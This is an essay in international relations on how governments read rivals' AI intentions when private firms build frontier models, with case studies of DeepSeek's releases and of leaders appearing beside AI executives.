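# Reading state intentions when frontier AI is built by private firms

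## How states read each other's intentions, and what changes when firms build the technology

Governments try to work out what other governments intend so they can decide whether to arm, bargain or leave a rival alone. Scholars of international relations have studied how they do this since the 1960s. AI makes intentions harder to read because private companies build most of the very capable systems. Officials in Washington and Beijing want to know whether the other government means to use such systems to dominate them, but the conduct their embassies and intelligence services can observe is largely corporate, such as a model release, a sale of chips or an interview with a chief executive.

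Misreading a rival's intentions could be dangerous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that rivals who see American AI development as a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if the decisive advantage they fear turns out to be technically impossible. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage expects companies and militaries to cut more corners on safety, for fear of being overtaken, if they cannot show one another that their AI work is unthreatening.

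### Why intentions are hard to observe

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis defined a state's intentions as how it expects to act across a wide range of future situations. Few of these expectations are worked-out plans. Often nobody has written them down, and a leader may not know what he would do until the situation arises, so even perfect espionage could not fully reveal a state's intentions.

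The available evidence usually fits more than one explanation. Jervis compares interpreting it to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close up and a basketball further away can cast the same image on the retina, so an observer with no other clue can guess wrong without having reasoned badly. He thinks diplomacy is usually like this, because the real clues come mixed with noise and deliberate deception. Observers interpret the evidence using what they already believe, and they rely on those beliefs more when the evidence is more ambiguous. Churchill's view of Hitler happened to be correct, but on Jervis's account he fitted each ambiguous fact to his existing view much as Chamberlain did.

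Jervis's Hypothesis 8 is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thinks erring towards suspicion may still serve a government's own values if misplaced trust would do far more harm than a needless arms race.

General-purpose technology makes the ambiguity worse. Jervis later argued that rivals can relax a little when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because each can then protect itself without frightening the other. Foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks, have no such visible difference. In *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he was at OpenAI, Alan Hickey (2024) points out that their breadth makes it easy to turn a civilian model to military use, so the decision to build one reveals little about how the builder's government intends to use it.

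Asking the rival does not reveal much either. A peaceful government would say that it does not seek domination, but so would a government that sought it and wanted to delay resistance, so listeners cannot tell the two apart by their words alone. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk" because making them requires no sacrifice. Patell and Guest think that years of consistent emphasis from many officials may shift a rival's estimate a little, but they would not rely much on private assurances when the stakes are high.

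### Signals, indices and costly signals

Robert Jervis's 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, sorts evidence of intentions into signals and indices. Jack Snyder summarises the distinction in *Robert Jervis*, a 2000 account of his colleague's work. A signal is a statement or act that a government means others to read, and it can be easy to send. An index is behaviour that observers trust because it is too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. A government can easily renounce military AI at a press conference, but it would find it harder to fake where its engineers and electricity go. Snyder treats the pair as forerunners of "cheap talk" and "costly signals", which is roughly right, though an index need not be addressed to anybody. That difference matters for AI because most of what companies do is addressed to customers and investors. An index is also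 evidence about a particular actor. A product launch may be very hard to fake and may tell an observer a great deal about the company, while carrying almost no information about the government of the country where the company has its offices.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make others believe a statement that is easy to make. A leader who ties his hands will suffer later, but only if he fails to follow through, as when voters punish him for breaking a public promise. A leader who sinks costs spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war at the outset. Fearon acknowledged that the first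 result conflicts with history, because leaders have bluffed, and he left this as a puzzle. Dan Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands, because a government that cannot back out may be dragged into the wrong war.

Fearon's leaders want to look determined, but a state that wants to look harmless faces the problem of reassurance. Andrew Kydd (2000) gave the standard account of this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Two states might both prefer cooperation, yet each fears that the other is waiting to exploit it. Kydd's central result is that a trustworthy state can prove itself with a costly signal if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. The signal must be large enough that an exploiter would not want to send it. In Kydd's later account of the end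 of the Cold War, the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe were far more reassuring than Mikhail Gorbachev's friendly words. Brandon Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. A gesture that would reassure often leaves even an honest sender more exposed, so honest states hesitate, which makes them harder to tell from the others. Reassurance is harder still for a rising state, because its good behaviour while weak may be a poor guide to its behaviour once strong.

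Yoder also states the condition that the rest of this literature depends on, and that people often get slightly wrong. A signal is informative because of what a *dishonest* sender would lose by sending it. A signal can therefore be credible even if an honest government loses nothing by sending it, while even a ruinous sacrifice is uninformative if an aggressor would have made it just as willingly.

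### Four kinds of cost, applied to AI

The fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI is *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It uses four kinds of cost where Fearon had two. The other two come from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek noticed that Fearon's categories differ both in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Together these distinctions give four combinations, and scholars had named only two of them.

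| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testbeds and other evaluation facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
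| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

A government that votes for a rule on military AI in a multilateral body loses nothing at the time, but its reputation suffers if others catch it breaking the rule. Money spent on a testbed cannot be recovered, whatever the government does afterwards. Verification has to be funded every year, and Quek notes that a sender may stop paying, so a promise of future instalments sometimes needs the support of tied hands, meaning a penalty for breaking the promise. Interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, are the least obvious entry in the table. Presumably a developer who gives up time and perhaps performance to build them recovers some of that loss later by fielding systems that others are willing to trust.

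Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the four kinds of signal. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more believable than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. For the fourth, reducible costs, even a small cost raised credibility. Foreign ministries may judge signals differently from experimental subjects, but the finding counts against the hope that many small gestures will add up to trust.

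Yoder's condition applies to the whole table. A country with aggressive plans for AI would also want good testbeds, since untested military systems fail. So although a testbed is expensive, building one would hardly be enough alone to distinguish a restrained government from an ambitious one.

The third case study in *Decoding Intentions* compares two companies. OpenAI published a long "system card" describing GPT-4's risks when it launched the model. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up potential revenue. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought Anthropic's delay was the more telling signal and classed it as an installment cost. Anthropic provided a larger example in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided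 not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattack, and gave selected partners access for defensive work. Companies can also loosen their commitments, and the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* discusses one such case. In each of these episodes, a company sent the signal and could hope to change only what others believed about that company.

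Foreign observers hear the companies and the government at the same time. CSET calls sending more than one signal at once multivalent signalling, and the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. If a president promises restraint and the leading laboratories adopt matching rules, each makes the other easier to believe. If the president promises restraint while a chief executive talks of winning a race, the foreign analyst has to decide whom to believe, and it is easy to pick whichever statement fits the view he already holds. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may assess costs differently from governments or from companies elsewhere, so a delay that looks like a great sacrifice to a ministry may have been a small one for the firm.

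### When the visible actor is a firm

In late 2026, three American companies make the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's best model first, OpenAI's second and Google's newest third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). China's strongest models also come from private firms. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

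Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its maker cannot take the model back once it is released. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a later developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without repeating all the work. According to *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, in the newsletter Stratechery, the commercial result is that OpenAI and Anthropic lose tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which open competitors, mostly Chinese, then distil to give away something nearly as good. Export controls are government rules on which goods, software or access a company may supply to foreigners, but the company decides whether to sell what the rules allow.

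Foreign governments see all of these events, but nothing shows them who made the decisions. Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observes that AI companies cannot choose which of their actions others will treat as informative, and that they may not have intended any message. She was thinking mainly of users and regulators, but the point applies even more to rival governments, which have stronger reasons to look for a message and fewer ways to ask what the company meant.

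Jervis's Hypothesis 7 bears directly on how such a government will read what it sees. He proposed that actors often fail to realise that an action meant to convey one image may convey another because it did not turn out as planned. This can happen because the means are too crude. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both wanted to keep limits on bombing, but their aim was so poor that neither understood what its own raids looked like from the ground. It can also happen because the people on the spot depart from their instructions. In the late 1880s, the German and American governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents in the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying orders and that the other side's conduct was official policy. Each therefore saw a hostile response to a policy it believed to be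 friendly, and grew more suspicious.

Hypothesis 9 explains why the Samoan mistake is easy to make. Actors tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis attributes this largely to unfamiliarity. A government knows about its own quarrels, leaks and botched orders, but sees only the finished acts of a foreign government. It explains those acts as part of a rational plan, though it knows such an explanation would not fit its own policies. He mentions the same habit in domestic politics, where Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each thought the other party was more united.

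His title calls these hypotheses, and he supports them with well-chosen episodes rather than counts of how often states misread each other. They also describe governments and their officials. The consuls in Samoa disobeyed their instructions, but an AI company may have received none, which makes its conduct weaker evidence of government policy than a consul's. An observer who already expects central direction will not easily notice this difference.

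There is some evidence of this habit in AI. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory with a Californian parent company.

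It isn't simply a blunder, though. Patell and Guest use the example while defending their choice to write about the American government when companies do the building, and their other reasons are substantive. The government can buy what it needs, as it did with military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that carried a ceiling of $200 million, and it may draw closer to the companies as the technology grows more important. A foreign planner who asks what the United States could *do* with a private model is right to count it as American power. He goes wrong when he infers intention from capability and treats the company's decision to build or release the model as the government's. Lawyers have formal tests for when a state must answer for private conduct, but the planner is asking a factual question about who made the decision.

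### An illustrative calculation

Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on that question. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real country or release.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.30 that a rival state seeks dominance through AI. A firm in that state then releases a powerful model. Let *d* be the chance that the state decided the matter, which leaves 1 − *d* for the firm. If the state decides and seeks dominance, the release happens with probability 0.8. If the state decides and does not seek dominance, the figure is 0.2. If the firm decides, it is 0.6 either way, because the firm is thinking about its market. The chance of seeing the release is then

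- 0.8*d* + 0.6(1 − *d*) if the state seeks dominance, and
- 0.2*d* + 0.6(1 − *d*) if it does not.

An observer who assumes the other side is fully centralised sets *d* = 1. The release then looks four times as likely from a dominance-seeking state as from any other, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises his probability of hostile intent from 0.30 to 0.63. If the state in fact decides only one such release in ten, *d* is 0.1, and the probability of the release is 0.62 from a dominance-seeking state and 0.56 from any other. The correct estimate of hostile intent is then 0.32, because the release is almost no evidence about the state, and the observer's estimate is about twice what it should be.

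The error grows with repetition. After three such releases, each decided separately in the same way, an observer who assumes central control reaches an estimate of 0.96, when the correct figure is 0.37. He would not be able to detect the mistake from the releases themselves, because each one is what he would expect under central control.

The calculation assumes that a state seeking dominance is no more likely than any other to make the release decision itself. This assumption favours the firm-centred reading and may be false. If such a state decided three releases in ten and other states one in ten, a single release would justify a probability of 0.34 that the state seeks dominance, instead of 0.32. The difference is small with these numbers, but it would be larger if ambitious governments controlled their AI firms closely and other governments left theirs alone. In that case, signs of government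 control would themselves be evidence of intent.

The same arithmetic makes reassurance harder. If the firm holds the model back, an observer who assumes *d* = 1 credits the government with restraint and lowers his estimate from 0.30 to 0.10. At *d* = 0.1, he should have lowered it only to 0.27. A government therefore earns very little trust when its companies happen to be cautious, and to reassure others it would have to make a credible promise of its own.

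## DeepSeek's releases, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It published the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. A week later DeepSeek's free chatbot led the iPhone download charts in the United States, Britain, China and three other countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* Investors sold AI shares heavily, and the big companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. Much of the American reaction treated all this as news about the Chinese government.

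Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had already set up that trades on mathematical models. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026) describes the round DeepSeek was raising in June 2026 as its first external funding, so the company had no outside investors, private or public, when it released R1.

DeepSeek's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeated this aim to investors several times in May 2026. He then put about 20 billion yuan of his own money (roughly $2.8 billion) into the funding round, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), and that is much harder to fake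 than a statement to investors. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* notes that the lab had no visible path to profitability. A company that gives away its main product with no plan to profit looks as though somebody else must be paying, but as far as the public record shows, Liang was funding the lab himself.

### What Americans took R1 to mean

President Trump called R1 a "wakeup call", a judgement about the American lead that is not evidence of who in China had decided what. Tye Graham and P.W. Singer quote the remark in Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* and add that what each side believed about DeepSeek might matter as much as what the company had achieved.

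Others saw DeepSeek as the product of a system that the state had built, a case Jessie Yin makes for the Atlantic Council. Chinese spending on research and development (R&D) grew by 126 per cent between 2016 and 2024. By one estimate she cites, government grants, off-budget financing and tax incentives accounted for about 60 per cent of Chinese R&D spending in 2020. The federal government's share in the United States was 18 per cent in 2022. Yin argues that DeepSeek drew on the universities and AI funding that China's policies created. She also says that DeepSeek, unlike Huawei or the carmaker BYD, had received no extensive direct benefits from the government.

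Yin's argument is mostly right, I think most readers would grant, about where Chinese engineers come from.

Foreign governments can learn little about Beijing's intentions from DeepSeek's success, because Beijing had already announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The company's success is evidence about capability, since it suggests that the policy may be working.

OpenAI went further in its March 2025 submission to the White House, in which Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel the firm to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. Lehane gives no figure or source for the subsidy, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Yin's account. OpenAI also had something to gain, because it used the same document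 to ask Washington to override state AI laws and protect AI companies' use of copyrighted material, and to suggest that allied countries might have to ban some Chinese models. Lehane's point about compulsion is sounder, because Chinese companies do have to obey Chinese law, but the government's power to compel DeepSeek is poor evidence that it has done so.

Members of Congress came closest to calling R1 a deliberate move by Beijing. In February 2025 Representative Darin LaHood referred to DeepSeek as a "CCP company", in a statement quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Two months later came the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), whose subtitle describes the company as the CCP's latest tool for spying and stealing. Its executive summary lists four findings:

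- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated as a Chinese military company.
- It shapes its answers to fit CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It very probably trained its model by unlawful distillation of American ones, a charge that American labs have since made against other Chinese firms.
- It appears to use Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States restricts from export to China.

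All four findings could be true of a company that had never discussed the release with its government. The censorship finding involves the state most directly, but it concerns a legal duty rather than a decision about R1. The committee also cites Graphika, a social media analysis firm, which found that accounts affiliated with China celebrated the model when it came out. Beijing's propagandists would also have celebrated a success that surprised them, so the finding would be stronger evidence of state involvement if the accounts had started promoting the model before its release.

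The idea of a "calculated gesture" comes from Mansfield (2025), in *China's DeepSeek-R1*, an article on a space-industry news site. He thought the timing and manner of the release suggested a deliberate strategy, and he compared the free model to an olive branch. But he attributed the strategy to DeepSeek, not Beijing, and presented the idea as one interpretation that few others had taken up.

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office for the second time. The timing does look suspicious, but a coincidence isn't very remarkable given how often DeepSeek was releasing products. Its list of releases for developers (DeepSeek, 2025) shows a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, an updated chat model on 10 December, a larger model called V3 on 26 December and the phone app on 15 January. With R1 itself, that makes five releases in 62 days, or roughly one every twelve days.

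### Beijing's part before the release

The Chinese leadership's reaction suggests that it had not expected R1. *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. The paper infers this from what officials did and does not quote anyone admitting to it. It traces how Beijing's confidence in Chinese AI has risen and fallen since 2017. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, officials concluded that China had fallen behind, and they softened their draft rules on generative AI partly to help companies catch up. Their confidence returned only after R1. If the government had been running the project, its confidence would presumably have returned earlier.

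Someone in government had noticed Liang by the day R1 was released, since he attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang that day. He attended another with Xi Jinping four weeks later. DeepSeek had released V3 the month before R1, which is enough to explain his invitation to the first meeting.

The funding evidence is stronger. State money was plentiful. Carnegie cites research that counted an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and Beijing later steered this system towards AI. A firm the state wanted to build up would have been an obvious recipient, but DeepSeek reached the frontier without selling shares to outside investors. It may have had tax breaks or cheap premises, as many Chinese technology firms do, but these would not normally give officials a say over when a model is released.

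Graham and Singer report that DeepSeek mainly used Nvidia H800s, a version with slower connections between chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek probably also drew on a stockpile of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips for earlier work. Some people suspect that it obtained restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore, and authorities in the United States and Singapore have investigated. If it did, that would show that DeepSeek badly wanted chips, as every Chinese lab did, but not whether the state had directed the purchases.

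Beijing did have one formal point of contact with the industry, a filing requirement for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, recorded 238 such services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Its audits concentrate on how models answer politically sensitive questions. The filing system gives the state a veto over what Chinese users see, which is far less control than choosing which firm should publish which model.

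An official could still have spoken privately with Liang, and outsiders might never learn of it. On the public evidence, though, the chance that Beijing made the decision to release R1 looks small, perhaps one in ten or less. Observers who accept that figure should hardly change their estimate of Beijing's intentions because of R1.

### The state moves towards the firm

Chinese officials were quickly enthusiastic about DeepSeek. Pan Helin, an expert with the industry ministry, praised it as proof that China could do without American chips, although the company had trained its models on them. Nover reports in *How DeepSeek changed China’s AI ambitions* that in March 2025 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said of American export controls that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". Chinese military analysts wrote about using DeepSeek's models for battlefield decisions and drones. They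 counted a private firm's product as national power, as researchers writing about AlphaGo had done.

According to Carnegie, state-owned enterprises and local governments also rushed to adopt the models despite heavy debts, partly because provincial officials wanted to look competent and attract investment. Much the same had happened after the national AI plan of 2017. So even this adoption was less centralised than it looked from abroad, and many officials were guessing what Beijing would reward.

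According to reports that Carnegie cites, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, then began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Beijing also told leading AI researchers, including those outside DeepSeek, to avoid travelling to the United States.

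State investors arrived later still. China's national AI fund took part in the 2026 round, in which DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang, the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL supplied about 35 billion of that, according to China Money Network. This leaves at most 15 billion for the national fund and the other investors, or about 4 per cent of the company at the reported valuation of $52–59 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in a second round that October. Registration records list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

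Beijing's later embrace of DeepSeek is little evidence that the state directed the company from the start. A government that had directed R1 would praise it, use it and guard the people who made it, but a government that first heard of R1 from the news would be about as likely to do the same. The order of events counts slightly against earlier direction. If Beijing had regarded DeepSeek as a strategic project in 2024, it would have had good reason to screen investors and hold passports then, before foreigners had heard of the company. Beijing may have stayed away to avoid attention, but if both the presence and the absence of controls count as proof of direction, no evidence could count against it.

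Beijing's embrace of DeepSeek matters much more for what came afterwards. Since early 2025, officials have known what DeepSeek is and have had several ways to influence it. Carnegie expects Chinese AI companies to become more hesitant to depart from the party's unspoken preferences. A firm in that position may do what it thinks Beijing wants without being told to, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had been instructed.

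### V4 and the choice of chips

DeepSeek's remaining releases in 2025 were updates. It revised V3 in March and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Each is weaker evidence of the state's intentions than R1 was, because a competing company would update its models every few months whatever its government intended, and none of these versions caused a comparable shock abroad.

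Unlike DeepSeek's earlier releases, V4 was widely anticipated. Two weeks before it appeared, TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026) described it as a benchmark for China's progress and reported speculation about whose chips it would use. DeepSeek published a preview on 24 April 2026, again with open weights. It had let Chinese chipmakers, but not American ones, test the model in advance, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says that DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, "reportedly at Beijing's direction".

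This is the most specific report of state direction in DeepSeek's history, but it concerns only one of several decisions. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Huawei's processors are used for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Anyone trying to infer Beijing's intentions from the release has to ask separately who decided each part of it.

| Decision | R1, January 2025 | V4, April 2026 |
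|---|---|---|
| Paying for the work | Liang and his hedge fund | Liang and his hedge fund; the first outside round came two months later |
| Limits on political answers | Chinese law | Chinese law |
| Chips for training | DeepSeek, within or around American export rules | DeepSeek, still using Nvidia |
| Chips for running the model | DeepSeek, as far as is known | Huawei support, reportedly at Beijing's direction |
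| Publishing the weights | DeepSeek; no sign that officials considered it beforehand | DeepSeek; officials had more than a year to object |

Supporting Huawei also makes good commercial sense. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council told Nover in 2025 that Chinese companies had a long-term incentive to use domestic chips, even inferior ones, because nobody could predict which American chips they would be able to buy. According to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble*, DeepSeek expected the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, to fall substantially in the second half of 2026 as Huawei made more chips. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek's Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia's $5 trillion dominance?* (2026) mentions reported quotas for local chips and rules requiring companies to pair foreign hardware with Chinese hardware. If those reports are right, Beijing may have changed DeepSeek's incentives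 without giving it a specific order.

If Beijing did give the order, though, foreign governments would learn more from V4 than from R1 about how far Beijing is willing to direct the firm and how much it wants to escape dependence on American suppliers. They would still learn little about what Beijing wants to do with powerful AI, because a government would want its own chips whether it planned to dominate its neighbours or only feared the next round of export controls.

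When DeepSeek published R1's weights, officials may not have considered whether a Chinese company should give such a model away. By April 2026, they had had fifteen months to think about it and had ample means of stopping V4. They allowed the release, so Beijing evidently did not think keeping V4's weights secret was worth a public intervention. This is modest evidence against the view that China's leaders saw models of that quality as strategic weapons to hoard. It is only modest because V4 trailed the American frontier, and because open models can win a country foreign users and influence.

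### The releases of late 2026

DeepSeek completed the general release of V4-Pro in August 2026 and released V4.1-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, on 10 September. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) discusses the launch in the context of growing competition among Chinese developers on capability and price. DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash as better on several tests than the latest models from its domestic rivals Moonshot and Z.ai. It promised faster work and shorter outputs from its 17 October update. A company falling behind its domestic rivals would do all of this without state encouragement, so these models are weaker evidence of the state's intentions than V4, and probably no stronger than R1.

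That autumn, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed a July order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models, but leaves private businesses and individuals free to use them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A department can reasonably issue such an order because it fears what Beijing might one day compel the company to do, without believing that Beijing directed any of the releases. A Chinese analyst who took the ban as proof of that belief would be making his own mistake of attribution.

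China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models and some other technologies internationally. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm about this was overblown, since the draft would automatically approve open-source technology. They also report the view that the ministry mainly wanted to prevent sales of Chinese start-ups to Western buyers such as Meta, which had tried to acquire the AI company Manus. DeepSeek continued to release its work openly, publishing the October model under a permissive licence and then giving away the software it uses to run its models efficiently.

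If the ministry adopts the proposal, every later open release will have the government's formal permission. With automatic approval, that permission would show only that nobody had objected, but foreign observers will be tempted to treat it as an endorsement. They would learn more about Beijing's intentions from the first model the ministry refused to release.

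## Heads of government and AI company leaders on the same stage

Around noon on 20 January 2025, Liang Wenfeng had DeepSeek release R1 and then left for Zhongnanhai, the Beijing compound where China's leaders work. Premier Li Qiang was holding a meeting there about a draft report. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Liang was the only guest from a company that builds language models. The next day Donald Trump stood in the White House with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and announced a $500 billion plan for data centres.

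When a leader is pictured beside a company founder, foreign viewers may mistake the company's plan for state policy, or the leader's praise for an order to the company. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, an observer who thought the state decided one release in ten raised his estimate of hostile intent only from 0.30 to 0.32. If a photograph persuaded him that the state decided half of them, his estimate would rise to 0.43, even though the photograph did not change who made the decision.

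Governments rarely commit themselves to much on these occasions. The main ones of 2025 were:

| Occasion | AI company leaders present | Money announced | What the government undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang's meeting, 20 January | Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek | None | To present its work report in March, as it does every year |
| Launch of the Stargate data-centre project, 21 January | Sam Altman of OpenAI | $500 billion over four years, from companies and an Abu Dhabi fund | Executive orders to help data centres get electricity |
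| Xi Jinping's symposium, 17 February | Liang, with the heads of Tencent and Huawei among others | None | To end unreasonable fees and fines and make competition fairer |
| White House dinner, 4 September | Altman and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft | Each company's own investment figure | Help with electricity and permits |

### The premier's guest

Li's meeting was a routine consultation. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) describes the guests as experts, entrepreneurs and people from education, science, culture, health and sport. They included senior bankers, a university's party secretary and the champion gymnast Zou Jingyuan. Nobody seems to have taken Zou's attendance as a sign that Beijing was directing his work. Liang drew attention partly because he looked out of place. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese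 innovation*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity, contrasts his youthful appearance in the state broadcaster's footage with the grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state conglomerates around him.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* concluded that policymakers at the highest level had "now officially taken notice" of DeepSeek. The evidence supports little more than that. In January 2026 the chief executive of MiniMax, another AI developer, got the same invitation shortly after his company listed in Hong Kong. Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* counts him as only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. The premier's office seems to invite whichever AI founder is doing well at the time.

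Liang's advice also had no visible effect on policy. The report Li was drafting reaffirmed "AI+", a programme for spreading AI through the economy, but China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* notes that the previous year's report had introduced the programme, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek.

### Stargate as a national project

Altman shared the White House stage with Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Fortune (2025) reported that Son described $100 billion as the start and $500 billion over four years as the goal. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* names the first shareholders as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's government set up in 2024. Trump presented the project as a triumph for America, but the American government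 put in no money, while the Emirati state held a stake through MGX.

OpenAI itself encouraged readers to see the data centres as a national project, promising that they would "secure American leadership in AI" and provide a strategic capability to protect the United States and its allies. A company that wants electricity, permits and the president's goodwill has good reason to write like this whatever the government intends. A Chinese analyst could still accurately quote the passage as evidence that America's leading laboratory was building a strategic asset with the president's blessing, and would be wrong only if he supposed that the president had ordered it.

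The Decoder's launch report, *The Stargate Project*, says that work had begun before Trump announced the project, so his announcement cannot explain why it started. The executive orders he promised on energy might explain some of its later speed. A planner in Beijing could reasonably treat the construction as the companies' decision and the easing of power supply as the government's. Only the easing of power supply is evidence of American policy, and it is fairly weak evidence, since a government that wanted only jobs and cheaper computing would do the same.

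Within a day or so of Stargate's launch, Elon Musk, who was then running a cost-cutting office for Trump, wrote on his social network X that the project's backers did not have the money. Musk owned a rival AI company and was feuding with Altman, so his remark is weak evidence about SoftBank's finances. It is more useful as evidence about the government. If Stargate had been a state programme under firm central control, one of the president's own aides would presumably not have called it unfunded in public so soon after the launch.

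Musk's claim about the money was partly right in January but looked weaker by autumn. At the launch, OpenAI said only that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion. In September 2025 SoftBank (2025) and its partners announced five more sites, which brought the plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. They expected to secure the full commitment by the end of the year. These were still commitments, though, and at the main site in Abilene, Texas, two of eight planned data centres were running at about that time. Foreign observers who want evidence that is hard to fake would learn more from counting running data centres than from studying who attended the launch.

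### Xi and the entrepreneurs

Xi's meeting of 17 February 2025 was his first of its kind since November 2018, according to Caixin's *Xi Emphasizes Private Sector’s Role in Rare Meeting with Business Titans* (2025). Investors traded on who was there and who was not, some of which they had to work out from television. State media identified six speakers, who came from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the animal-feed company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and Xiaomi. CGTN (2025), the state's English-language channel, pointed to video for other familiar faces, among them Liang, the founder of DeepSeek, and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whose public fall had come to stand for Beijing's crackdown on technology companies. Liang sat in the front row but was not one of the six speakers. His absence from a list that included an animal-feed company is a reason to doubt that the meeting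 was a council on AI strategy.

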